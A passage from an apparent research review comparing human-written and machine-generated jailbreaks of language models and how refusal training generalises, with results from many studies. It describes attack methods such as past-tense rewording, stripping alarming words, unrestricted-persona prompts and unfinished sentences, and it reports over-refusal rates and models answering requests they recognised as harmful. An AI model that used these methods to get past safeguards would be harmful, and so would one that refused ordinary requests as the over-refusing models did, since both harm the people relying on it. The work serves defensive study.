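|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| Self-harm | B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| Self-harm | C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |
| Medical advice | A | 67.10% | 1.70% | 78.81% |
| Medical advice | B | 60.27% | 68.40% | 81.41% |
| Medical advice | C | 32.19% | 29.20% | 50.19% |

On self-harm, guard model B passed four times as many of NodeSyn's machine-written questions as human-written ones, but it passed fewer generic machine-written questions than human-written ones. In four of the six rows, the generic questions got through less often than the human-written ones, so machine authorship alone cannot explain the gap.

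The model that wrote the generic medical questions had instructions to add urgency or an emotional reason and to try to get around a refusal. Guard model A stopped nearly all of these questions but let through two thirds of the human-written ones. Crude machine persuasion can evidently make a prompt easier to catch.

The amount of detail mattered even when a machine wrote every question. Rashid and colleagues compared NodeSyn questions based on two levels of subtopics with questions based on all three, this time measuring the share of unsafe answers from four chat models. Adding the third level raised the average share from 13.76% to 16.47% on self-harm and from 24.86% to 29.78% on medical advice.

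The human and machine questions also had different purposes. The human-written self-harm set came from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in online forums, so presumably nobody wrote it to get past a safeguard. Many NodeSyn questions were written from the viewpoint of researchers or health professionals, and a guard model may sometimes be right to pass those. The comparison therefore doesn't separate any effect of authorship from the effects of dataset, purpose and complexity.

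### Persuading people and persuading models

Machines are more persuasive than people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

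The researchers attribute most of this advantage to how much information an AI can produce quickly. When they held the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT‑5.5 similarly did about as well as people when it had only one attack and no access to the target. In both settings, much of the machine's lead depended on doing more than a person could in the same time.

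There are some reasons to expect that an AI that can out-argue a champion debater can also out-argue a safety-trained model. Language models learn from human writing, and persuasion techniques from social science work on many of them. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, attackers that scored well on subjects such as psychology were more successful.

But the source of the advantage may not carry over to attacks on models. A person who receives a rapid stream of facts can't check them all and may be impressed, whereas a target model takes in a long message at once and may already have been trained on the facts. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI also had to shift an opinion or win a donation from someone with no training to resist, while an attacker has to obtain a specific output that the target has been trained to withhold. A target could accept every point about the value of open research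 and still refuse to give the recipe. Even a capable model can be a poor attacker, as Qwen3 235B was in Hagendorff and colleagues' study.

The long, jargon-filled messages in that study are a hint that sheer volume might also work on models. However, the tactic count measures only how often the attackers used jargon, not whether it helped them.

None of these studies tested the same persuaders, human and machine, on both people and models, so we don't know whether being good at persuading people goes with being good at persuading models. A teenager who is good at inventing odd scenarios might attack models far better than a champion debater. We also don't know whether a model that has learned to resist a person's argument would resist a longer and better-informed version from a machine. If it would, human-written persuasion is the right kind of training data and developers mainly need more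 of it.

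## Do models learn to refuse harmful intent or familiar wording?

A model that recognises the harmful intent behind a request should refuse it whether a person or a machine wrote it, but a model that relies on familiar wording can fail when an attack comes in a new style. This failure is a form of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a model has learned to refuse harmful intent or familiar wording, because most harmful requests in them also sound harmful. A model that has learned wording should answer harmful requests phrased in innocent language and refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Over-refusal is therefore a sign that a model has learned wording, but not proof, since a model that detects intent well may still refuse too much if its training made it very cautious. If new training makes a model answer fewer harmful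 requests only by making it refuse more harmless ones, the model has probably become more cautious without getting better at telling them apart.

"Intent" is imprecise here, because a model receives only the text, and two people can send the same sentence for different reasons. In most of these experiments, an attack counts as keeping the intent of the original request if a full answer would serve the same harmful goal.

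### A change of tense

A simple experiment made many researchers doubt that models refuse requests because of their harmful intent. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. Each target model received 20 rewordings per request, and the attack counted as successful on a request if GPT-4 judged at least one reply unsafe. Compared with direct requests, the reworded ones raised the success rate from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Repetition explains only part of this increase, since a single rewording worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. Under a stricter judge model, GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts was 65%.

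The rewordings contained no argument or disguise. For most models, they worked on nearly every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on requests involving harassment, disinformation or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on vocabulary to decide what to refuse.

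However, changing the tense also changes the meaning somewhat, since a history student might well ask how people once did something. Rewording requests in the future tense changed the grammar just as much but worked less often, on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps the training data contained more requests about hypothetical events, or perhaps the models treated questions about history as more innocent. If the second explanation is right, the models were responding to meaning but wrongly classified the requests as harmless.

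The gap was easy to close. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. To limit over-refusal, they added different amounts of ordinary conversation to the training data. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success rate, 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
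|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

At 2%, the model lost most of its weakness to the attack, with little increase in over-refusal. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off. They apparently tested over-refusal on requests in their original tense, so we can't tell whether the model also learned to refuse innocent questions about history.

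The attack also worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, succeeding on 84% of requests for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although the answers were often less specific. Summaries of the models' reasoning often mentioned that a request might be harmful, so the models seem to have detected the danger, but they answered anyway because the question was about the past.

A 2026 retest of the past-tense disguise on three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters found success rates between 16.5% and 32%. It does not show how the largest current models would do. Franco found that other fixed disguises had almost stopped working on Anthropic's recent models, and I would guess the same is true of the past tense.

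### Taking out the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) ran a more drastic test in *Intent Laundering*. They used GPT-5.1 to rewrite harmful requests without the words that usually mark them as harmful, while keeping their purpose. They then tried the rewritten requests on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies, counting an attack as successful if the reply served the original harmful purpose and would be practical in the real world.

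Averaged over the ten models, the success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on 207 requests from AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% on 200 requests from HarmBench. Each request got only one rewrite. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AdvBench rate rose from 1.93% to 82.61%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming language drives refusals more than harmful intent does. They also suspect that developers' internal tests and training data rely on the same language.

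The result suggests that good scores on AdvBench are a poor guide to how a model handles subtler requests. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot detect intent, because many of the rewrites changed not only the vocabulary but also the context, moving the request into an invented setting. And if a rewrite removes every sign of harm, a careful human reader might answer it too. Testing whether a model can detect intent in such language would also require harmless requests in the same indirect style, to see whether the model treats them differently from the harmful ones.

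### Training a model to reason before it refuses

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the refusals models are trained to give. A short stock refusal, in their view, is so easy to learn that a model can produce it from superficial cues, without using what it learned about danger in pretraining. When they plotted the internal representations of their refusal-trained model, plainly worded illegal requests formed a separate group, but disguised ones were mixed in with harmless requests.

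They also argue that the model had learned enough to respond more safely. They sampled up to 128 replies to each attack and counted the attack as a failure if any reply was safe. By this measure, the success rate of persuasion attacks on their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92% with one reply to 32% with 64 replies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused only 1.8% of the time, more or less at random, would produce at least one refusal in 64 replies about two thirds of the time. That would explain nearly all of the drop. An attacker who can try again also needs only one unsafe reply, which this measure doesn't account for.

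Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, replaces the stock refusal with an explained one. The training data comes from the following steps.

1. GPT-4o receives an illegal instruction together with guidelines on how to reason about it.
2. It works through the request, reflects on its own steps and gives them safety scores between 0 and 1.
3. It then writes a refusal that refers to the scores.
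4. Two other models discard examples in which the reasoning ignores the guidelines or the answer is not a refusal.
5. The target model trains on the original instruction, without the guidelines, and learns to produce both the reasoning and the refusal.

The user sees only the final answer. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 undisguised illegal instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the model replied once to each.

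| Attack | 8B, ordinary refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, ordinary refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The persuasion prompts use Zeng and colleagues' method, so language models wrote the attacks in the last three rows. Changing the training answers while keeping the same requests roughly halved the success rate of machine-written persuasion. When the smaller model was trained on more plain requests with ordinary refusals, its failure rate on persuasion rose from 84% with 800 illegal instructions to 92% with 5,000, while the reasoning version's failure rate fell from 72% to 44%.

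Still, an attack that works 44% of the time is a serious weakness. The method also helped much less on Meta's finished Llama 3 8B chat model, which already had Meta's safety training. There, it lowered the success rate of persuasion only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that work on a model's internal representations did much better, at 4% and 2%. But one of them was latent adversarial training, which made a similar Llama model refuse nearly every harmless prompt in one of Liu and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness in coding, mathematics and tool use, where few requests sound dangerous, so their scores barely measure over-refusal.

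In a smaller experiment in the same paper, ordinary refusal training failed 31.5% of the time on jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Adding reasoning alone only reduced this to 30%. Adding self-reflection reduced it to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow from the safety score reduced it to 4.5%. Before this last step, the model, like o1, could recognise that a request was harmful and still fail to refuse it. It sometimes gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score and then answered anyway.

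PAIR's successes often relied on invented roles or scenarios. When Wang and colleagues added a guideline about such roles and scenarios while the models were in use, PAIR's success rate fell to 14% for the smaller reasoning model and 4% for the larger one. The same guideline hardly helped the models with ordinary refusal training. The researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attacks that had worked, so the result shows only that reasoning models are easy to patch once those attacks are known.

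### The same seven forms for harmful and harmless requests

If role play appears only in harmful training prompts, a model can learn to refuse role play. One remedy is to add harmless requests in the same forms. WildJailbreak paired harmful and harmless prompts that used jailbreak tactics, and *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) later made this approach stricter. Its method, Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA), applies the same set of forms to every request, so that form alone doesn't predict whether the model should refuse.

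The training examples come from 250 harmful requests, taken from AdvBench in the main experiments, and 500 harmless ones. Each request appears in seven human-designed forms: academic research, fiction, safety consulting, a hypothetical case, two kinds of pressure to adopt an unrestricted persona, and rules on how to answer. This gives 1,750 harmful and 3,500 harmless examples, plus two undisguised versions of each harmful request. The target response for each disguised example restates the plain request and then gives the model's original answer to it, so the method needs no stronger model as a teacher.

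The researchers trained two versions. One of them, WIFA-Boost, uses only ordinary fine-tuning, in two stages. The first stage uses all the examples, and the second reuses the harmful ones along with the 500 harmless requests in their plain form.

The other version, A-GCRT, adds two losses that use the grouping directly. For each update, it takes three forms of one request and calculates a score for each:

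s(x) = (highest score of any refusing first token) − (highest score of any answering first token)

The scores here are the model's raw outputs for the first token after the restated request. A positive s means that the model leans towards refusing, and a negative s that it leans towards answering. With s̄ as the average of the three scores, the consistency loss is their variance:

L_cons = (1/3) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

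This falls to zero when the model leans equally far in the same direction for all three forms. But a model could achieve that by refusing everything, so an anchor loss sets the direction:

L_anchor = max(0, 5 − s̄) for a harmful request

L_anchor = max(0, 5 + s̄) for a harmless request

The total loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus 0.3 × (L_cons + L_anchor).

Suppose the scores for three forms of a harmful request are 6, 4 and −1. The model would refuse the first two forms and answer the third. The average score is 3, so the consistency loss is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 ≈ 8.7 and the anchor loss is 2. Together they add an extra loss of 0.3 × 10.7 ≈ 3.2 to the total. If the scores become 6, 5 and 5, the extra loss drops to about 0.07. If a harmless request had the original three scores, its anchor loss would be 8 instead of 2, and the extra loss would be about 5.0.

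### Safety gains and over-refusal

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On 15 attack families not used in training, the average attack success rate across the three models fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and to 12.4% with A-GCRT. The table shows the results for Qwen. The two kinds of persuasive rewording come from SORRY-Bench, and the harmless requests are 1,319 borderline prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

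| Training | Success rate, 15 unseen attacks | Logical appeals refused | Misrepresentations refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary refusals | not tested | 8.2% | 18.4% | 78.9% |
| WIFA-Boost | 9.5% | 23.2% | 59.3% | 56.0% |
| A-GCRT | 16.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 17.4% |

Ordinary refusal fine-tuning tripled over-refusal, yet the model still refused few of the persuasive requests, as we would expect if it had learned to recognize familiar wording. WIFA-Boost was considerably safer, but it also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the original model, so some of its gain probably comes from a greater tendency to refuse any request. On Qwen, A-GCRT reduced both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. This is the best evidence in the study that training can make refusals depend more on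 what is being requested.

A-GCRT raised over-refusal on the same benchmark for the other two models, from 30.9% to 38.9% for Llama and from 16.1% to 28.5% for Mistral, though WIFA-Boost raised it more. The result on Qwen also depended on the constant in the anchor loss. Over-refusal was 17.4% with the constant at 5, but rose to 29.3% at 2.5 and 49.4% at 7.5.

It is also unclear whether sharing the seven forms reduces over-refusal. In Qwen, training on the harmful examples alone gave an over-refusal rate of 65.6%. Adding harmless requests in the same forms, without restating the plain request, raised it to 76.0%. If the model had been using the forms as a cue to refuse, those examples should have lowered the rate. Only the consistency and anchor losses together brought it below that of the original model. The consistency loss alone left it at 74.5% and the anchor loss alone at 48.7%.

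AdvBench may also be a poor source for teaching models to recognize harmful intent. Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates from its 520 requests and had 207 left. Wu and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so their 250 requests must include some near-duplicates. But a second collection of harmful requests gave similar overall results, so the method does not seem to depend on AdvBench.

### How much of this is protection against machine persuasion?

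At least four of the 15 unseen families use a language model to write or reword the attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, and the past- and future-tense rewordings. Two others, AutoDAN and Fuzzer, search automatically for prompts that work. None is a persuasive conversation over several turns, though PAIR is probably the closest because it can use ordinary argument.

| Attack, average of three models | Original | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
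|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 50.0% | 8.2% | 18.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 29.0% | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| Past tense | 25.8% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Future tense | 13.8% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Average of these four | 29.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Average of the other eleven | 53.6% | 9.6% | 12.0% |

Training on seven human-designed forms protected the models against attacks written by language models. WIFA-Boost cut the success of the four attacks written by language models by about two thirds, compared with about four fifths for the other eleven. The larger reduction is unsurprising because five of the eleven are well-known prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, as did two of the seven training forms. An "unseen" attack was absent from the training but may still resemble attacks that were included.

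The researchers did not run the 15 attacks on a model with ordinary refusal training, so we don't know how much of the protection is due to WIFA. Such a model might have resisted many of them too, by refusing most requests that looked suspicious.

Results on persuasion itself were much worse. After WIFA-Boost, Qwen refused fewer than a quarter of the requests with a logical appeal, Llama refused 16.6%, and Mistral refused 1.6%. The highest refusal rate for any model and training set was 43%. The models had seen something like these appeals in training, since one of the seven forms gives an academic reason for the request and another gives a professional one.

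These refusal rates depend on which model judges the responses. When GPT-4o replaced the study's usual judge, the measured refusal rate for A-GCRT's version of Qwen rose from 9.3% to 22.0% on logical appeals and from 20.9% to 41.6% on misrepresentations. On requests written in a simple cipher, the original Qwen's refusal rate was 10.2% with the usual judge and 97.7% with GPT-4o. The cipher accounts for about 70% of A-GCRT's reported improvement across the five SORRY-Bench rewordings that the study used, so most of that improvement may not be real. Qwen's over-refusal still fell with GPT-4o as judge, from 23.2% to 16.6%.

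All three models are small and date from 2024. A larger model may already represent the purpose of a request much more clearly, in which case the same training could work better or be unnecessary.

### Requests that stop mid-sentence

Fine-tuning can also fail to carry over between attacks that look very similar. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence, which can lead a model to continue the text. They distinguished nine kinds of phrase at the point where the request breaks off, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. These requests were of three kinds, two with such a phrase and one ending in a comma.

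The model improved greatly on only one kind in the training data, in which the phrase introduces a method, and on only one kind left out of it. It became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds left out. Kim and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut. A distinctive phrase can serve as a warning sign, but a common one such as "for example" occurs in too many harmless sentences to be one. The same training made Qwen3 4B produce harmful text more often.

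The models seem to have learned to refuse familiar wording, but they may instead have detected the harm all along and still finished the sentence, because pretraining gives them a strong tendency to do so. In the original models, refusals usually appeared only after the unfinished sentence had ended. The training set as described also contained only harmful requests, so it didn't teach the models to treat harmless unfinished sentences differently.

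The weakness matters most for open models, whose users can leave out the usual chat formatting. Without that formatting, breaking off the request raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 32.9% to 57.9%, but with it the rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. The attack was effective against Qwen3 4B with or without the formatting.

### What the refusal direction can and cannot say

Researchers have also looked for the answer inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

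r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result is a direction in that space. To erase it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They did this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. With the direction erased, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. With the direction added, they refused harmless ones, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga.

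So refusals on many different topics seem to depend on the same direction, which would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate rule for each phrase. But the experiment does not show whether an understanding of harm or a count of alarming words activates that direction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for refusal, harm, danger or something that has no simple name. Their harmful requests came partly from AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections that Golchin and Wetter found to be full of alarming language, so the direction may partly reflect vocabulary.

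The paper also tested one attack, a string of odd characters optimised against a small Qwen model. The string reduced the model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. The test covered only one string and one model, and the string has little in common with persuasion.

Later work complicates the idea of a single switch. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and replies to unclear requests. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. Strengthening refusal this way does not help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which may be why crude refusal training causes so much over-refusal.

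*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models also have a direction for harmfulness, distinct from the one for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that a model may refuse a request it internally represents as harmless, so over-refusal is not always a failure to recognise intent.

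This suggests that the choice between intent and wording is incomplete. A model may fail to recognize that a persuasive request is harmful, or it may recognize the harm and still comply. The first failure calls for training that improves recognition, such as training on harmful and harmless requests written in the same style, while the second calls for a stronger link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method meant to strengthen this link by coupling the model's internal directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. It also reports that jailbreaks can suppress either direction before the model begins its response.

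Researchers could track the harmfulness and refusal signals through a long conversation to find out which failure machine persuasion causes. If the harmfulness signal stays high while the refusal signal fades, the attacker has not hidden its purpose, and refusals learned from human-written attacks might need only a better connection to the model's existing representation of harm. If both signals fade, the attacker has changed how the model represents the request.

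## Does robustness to one source of attacks protect against the other?

To test whether protection carries over, a developer can train a model on attacks from one source and compare how well it resists attacks from the other source before and after training. This doesn't require knowing how the model recognises attacks. There are four combinations of training and test source, and the evidence for them is uneven.

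| | Tested on human-written attacks | Tested on machine-generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written attacks | Weak evidence: small classifiers gained little protection against later attacks | Weak and conflicting evidence on single prompts, none on persuasive conversations |
| Trained on machine-generated attacks | Moderate evidence: good protection when the machine attacks borrowed from human ones | Better evidence, though from small models: protection ranges from almost none to almost complete |

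### One study with all four combinations

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built WildJailbreak, the dataset that Liu and colleagues later used for self-play. From public logs of chatbot conversations, they picked about 16,850 prompts that a moderation system had flagged and that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, starting from 35 that the researchers had identified by hand. Merging duplicates left 5,688 tactics.

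A language model wrote new attacks by reworking plain harmful requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The tactics therefore came from people, but their combinations and the wording were machine-generated. Filters removed attacks that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful purpose. The dataset also contains plain harmful and harmless requests, as well as harmless requests disguised with the same tactics.

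The researchers fine-tuned several copies of the base model Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 ordinary examples with refusals removed. One copy got no safety data. Another was also trained on public safety data, largely human-written, from Anthropic's crowdworker collection, Safe-RLHF, and the DAN jailbreak prompts. A third was also trained on 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that succeeded against each copy.

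| Safety training | DAN (human-written) | WildJailbreak (machine-written) | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Public safety data | 27.3% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% | 3.1% |

Training on the public data lowered the success rate of DAN by 39 points but lowered the success rate of the machine-written attacks by only 3. Training on WildJailbreak lowered them by 52 and 69 points, respectively. Each dataset had an advantage on attacks like its own, because DAN was part of the public data and the machine-written test came from the same pipeline as WildJailbreak's training set.

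The poor result for the public data probably has little to do with who wrote the attacks, since the model also became worse at refusing plain, undisguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the replies were the problem. The public datasets were designed for RLHF and contain pairs of replies, in which the preferred one only has to be better than the other, so a model trained to copy the preferred replies may copy some bad ones.

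The crowdworkers' prompts were also quite simple. By GPT-4's count, the ones in Anthropic's collection used an average of 1.8 tactics each, compared with 3.9 for Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts and 4.6 for PAIR's. The human jailbreaks from the chat logs used 6.3, more than either machine method, though that sample included only prompts that had already worked on a model. Human-written attacks evidently range from very simple to very elaborate, and training a model on the simple ones exposes it to little of what people can write.

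### Harmless lookalikes helped against human attacks

Jiang and colleagues also trained copies on parts of WildJailbreak. The last column of this table gives the share of disguised but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Part of WildJailbreak in training | DAN success rate | WildJailbreak success rate | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
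| Disguised requests, harmful only | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four parts | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training only on harmful machine-written attacks stopped almost all similar attacks, but the human-written DAN prompts still worked 44% of the time, which was no better than after training on plain requests. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises to the training data reduced DAN's success rate to 16%.

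A likely explanation is that the copy trained only on harmful attacks had learned to recognise the pipeline's style, which would explain why it also refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. Once harmless prompts had the same style, the model had to rely on the request itself, which is also what matters in a DAN prompt. The copy trained with lookalikes presumably also had more safety data, which may account for part of the improvement.

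This is probably the best evidence that training on machine-written attacks can protect against human ones. It less clearly shows transfer between two different sources, because the machine's tactics came from people. Some users in the chat logs may well have pasted in prompts much like DAN.

### Imitating human attackers

The idea of learning from human attacks to generate more by machine predates most jailbreak research. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested it on BERT-Large, a small classifier that had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In an existing dataset, people had written statements to fool classifiers over three rounds, with a stronger classifier in later rounds.

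The researchers trained the classifier on the first human round of about 16,900 examples, then added machine-generated attacks based on that round. Some came from TextFooler, an established method that replaces important words with similar ones. The others came from the researchers' own two methods, which used a language model trained to imitate the human attacks. One of these two also steered each new statement towards the intended correct answer.

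| Attacks added to human round 1 | Success of the added attacks on the original classifier | Accuracy on round 1 | Accuracy on round 2 | Accuracy on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 96% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Imitation | 76% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on human-written attacks alone gave little protection, even against later human-written attacks. Training on round 1 lowered the success rate of round 2 attacks only from 73% to 67%, and round 3 attacks still succeeded 71% of the time, the same as before. Training on the machine imitations helped more, but a score of 43.4% is still poor, since guessing among three answers would get about 33%.

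The attacks that most often fooled the original classifier were the least useful for training. Similarity to future attacks did not predict usefulness either. TextFooler's output was closer to the human attacks of round 2 than the simple imitations were, yet the imitations helped and TextFooler did badly. Wrong labels, which are common when an attack changes words, do not seem to explain the difference, since the researchers' own check found that 51% of TextFooler's examples had the right label, compared with 39% of the imitations. Sinha and colleagues do not know why these measures failed to predict which attacks would help.

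The imitator also needed many human examples to learn from. With 500, its attacks did not raise accuracy on round 2 above the 32.5% baseline, but with 1,024 they raised it to 36.5%. On a second task, detecting hate speech, the improvements on later rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

This history is useful, but the task was very different from persuading a chatbot because it had a correct answer and nothing to refuse. The later human rounds were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to fool the improved classifier. Someone who could study it might have found new weaknesses quickly.

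*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit in chat models. The researchers trained a language model to write requests that Vicuna 7B handled badly, then fine-tuned Vicuna on safe answers to them. On prompts from Anthropic's crowdworker collection, the rate of harmful replies fell from 5.4% to about 2%. However, the model that wrote the requests had started from prompts in that collection. Fine-tuning on requests from a version that had not learned to seek out failures worked about as well on these prompts, so the search for weaknesses added little protection against human attacks of this kind.

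At a much larger scale, GPT‑5.6 trained on GPT‑Red's attacks and resisted every human-written attack in a public competition, but those were prompt injections.

### Experienced people against well-tested defences

A good score against automated attacks can greatly overstate a model's robustness to human ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with four defences. These were RR, which alters the model's internal representations when it starts to produce something harmful; latent adversarial training; DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer; and Cygnet, a proprietary system. None had been trained against one particular attack from the test.

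The researchers used 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Up to three people worked on each goal separately, for at most 30 minutes each, and could send as many messages as they liked. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, each of which had to succeed with a single prompt. The table gives the share of goals achieved.

| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks | PAIR alone |
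|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% |

People also achieved 70.4% of the goals against Cygnet, whose developers had reported no successes for three of the six automated attacks, including PAIR. Cygnet looked safer than RR under automated attacks, but people found it easier to break. A developer who chose between defences by automated scores could therefore have picked the worse one.

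Latent adversarial training did badly here, even though it had caused extreme over-refusal in Liu and colleagues' test. The two tests may have used different versions of the method, but a defence that refuses many harmless requests may still fail to stop a patient human attacker.

The human attackers had advantages over the automated attacks, so these results don't show that people are better attackers than machines. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these goals took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had only one. The people could also adjust how random the model's replies were and keep trying until their time ran out. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually over several turns, because its code was not yet available.

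Many of the successful human attacks did not depend on persuasion either. The red teamers labelled each attack with its main tactic. Three tactics that worked against every defence were hiding the request among symbols or other text, building up to it through harmless-looking steps, and simply asking for it.

### Was it the people or the turns?

The successful attacks became a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, of 2,912 prompts across 537 conversations. Later researchers could therefore vary the number of turns while keeping what people had written. *M2S* (2025) describes three ways of converting each conversation into a single structured prompt, such as a list or code. On four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the converted prompts succeeded more often than the original conversations.

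Once a person had written an attack over several turns, it usually worked when sent as a single message. The turns may still have been important in writing it, because the red teamers could read each reply before deciding what to try next. The single-message format may itself also have disguised the attack. Some tactics, however, depended on conversation and worked best over several turns.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites the dataset as evidence that skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce. That is true, but single-turn attacks have no conversation to exploit, and automated attacks that use long conversations can also be very effective. In Yu and colleagues' tests, X-Teaming's conversations succeeded on about 95% of requests against the original Qwen2.5 7B. The human and automated attacks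 were tested on targets too different to show which are more effective.

Separating the two effects would require comparing people and machines with the same number of turns, attempts and goals. Without that comparison, the gap between 8% and 52% for RR is better evidence that single prompts are a weak test than that human authorship matters.

### One machine attacker is poor practice for another

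Protection can also fail to carry over when machines write all the attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using a small language model to produce attacks. For each method, they collected 1,024 prompts, fine-tuned a target model to refuse them, and then tested that model against the attacks from every other method.

The paper's own method, Active Attacks, periodically retrains the target to refuse everything the attacker has found so far, then restarts the attacker from scratch so that it has to find a different weakness. The other attackers faced a target that never changed. Three of them used reinforcement learning or a related technique. REINFORCE rewards success, while PPO with a novelty bonus also rewards prompts that are unlike earlier ones. GFlowNet aims to produce many successful prompts, each in proportion to how well it works,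 instead of settling on the best.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded after training, averaged over four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the training attacks | Success of that same source | Success of Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | n/a | 88.8% |
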